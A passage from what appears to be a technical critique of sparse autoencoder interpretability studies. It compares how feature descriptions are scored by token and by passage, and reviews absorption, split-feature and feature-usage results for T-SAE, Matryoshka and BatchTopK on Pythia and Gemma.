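Token-level scoring may put slow features at a similar disadvantage. For the Persistent SAE, Luo and colleagues scored the new strengths, not the states that the decoder reads. Suppose a passage on cosmology has 100 tokens, and a cosmology feature gets a new activation at eight of them, mostly commas and conjunctions. The description "cosmology" is correct for the passage, but the judge can't use it to guess which eight tokens activate the feature. If a feature activates on the word "white", its description is enough for the judge to pick out the tokens.

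Slowness alone may not explain why some features are harder to describe. On Pythia, all features average 0.86 and the fastest half average 0.93, so the slower half should average about 0.79. But the slowest 1% score 0.84. If the samples are representative, features in the middle of the speed range are the hardest to describe.

Wang and colleagues score whole passages of 128 tokens instead. Their judge reads a description and decides whether it fits four passages where the feature is active and four where it is not. If $r^+$ is the share of active passages that the judge accepts and $r^-$ the share of inactive ones that it rejects, the score is

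$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

A description that fits every passage scores 0, because the judge rejects none of the inactive ones. A description that fits all four active passages and two of the inactive ones scores 0.67.

Scoring by passage would give the cosmology feature credit for identifying the subject. But just as token-level scoring favours word features, passage-level scoring favours topic features, because most inactive passages will be about something else and easy to reject. Choosing inactive passages on related subjects would make the test harder. Scoring the slow features of a Persistent SAE by both token and passage would show how much of their low score comes from the choice of unit.

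### Absorption and unused features

Bhalla and colleagues write that the T-SAE is comparable to the Matryoshka SAE on absorption, the holes that specific features leave in general ones, and has even fewer split features, meaning cases where several features share one concept. Their table contradicts the second claim:

| | T-SAE | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| average absorption fraction | 0.24 ± 0.16 | 0.22 ± 0.16 |
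| full absorption | 0.28 ± 0.16 | 0.25 ± 0.17 |
| split features | 2.19 ± 1.74 | 1.96 ± 1.18 |

The T-SAE is slightly worse on all three measures, but the differences are too small to establish that it is worse overall. The test uses the first letters of words, so if the spreads are across 26 letters, the difference of 0.23 in split features has a standard error of about 0.4. The results are consistent with the claim of comparable absorption, but they are not evidence that the contrastive loss reduces splitting.

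The papers also differ on how much of its dictionary each method uses. In the T-SAE paper, 78% of the T-SAE's features were active at least once on Gemma's test text, compared with 76% for Matryoshka and 66% for BatchTopK. In the retraining, the T-SAE had the lowest share, with 75% of its 16,384 features active, compared with 87% and 92% for the baselines. The order reversed mainly because the baselines used far more of their features when Luo and colleagues trained them. On Pythia, the T-SAE was between the two baselines in the original comparison but well below both in the retraining, at 79% compared with 91% for BatchTopK and 96% for Matryoshka. These shares depend on the amount of test text and on how training revives unused features.
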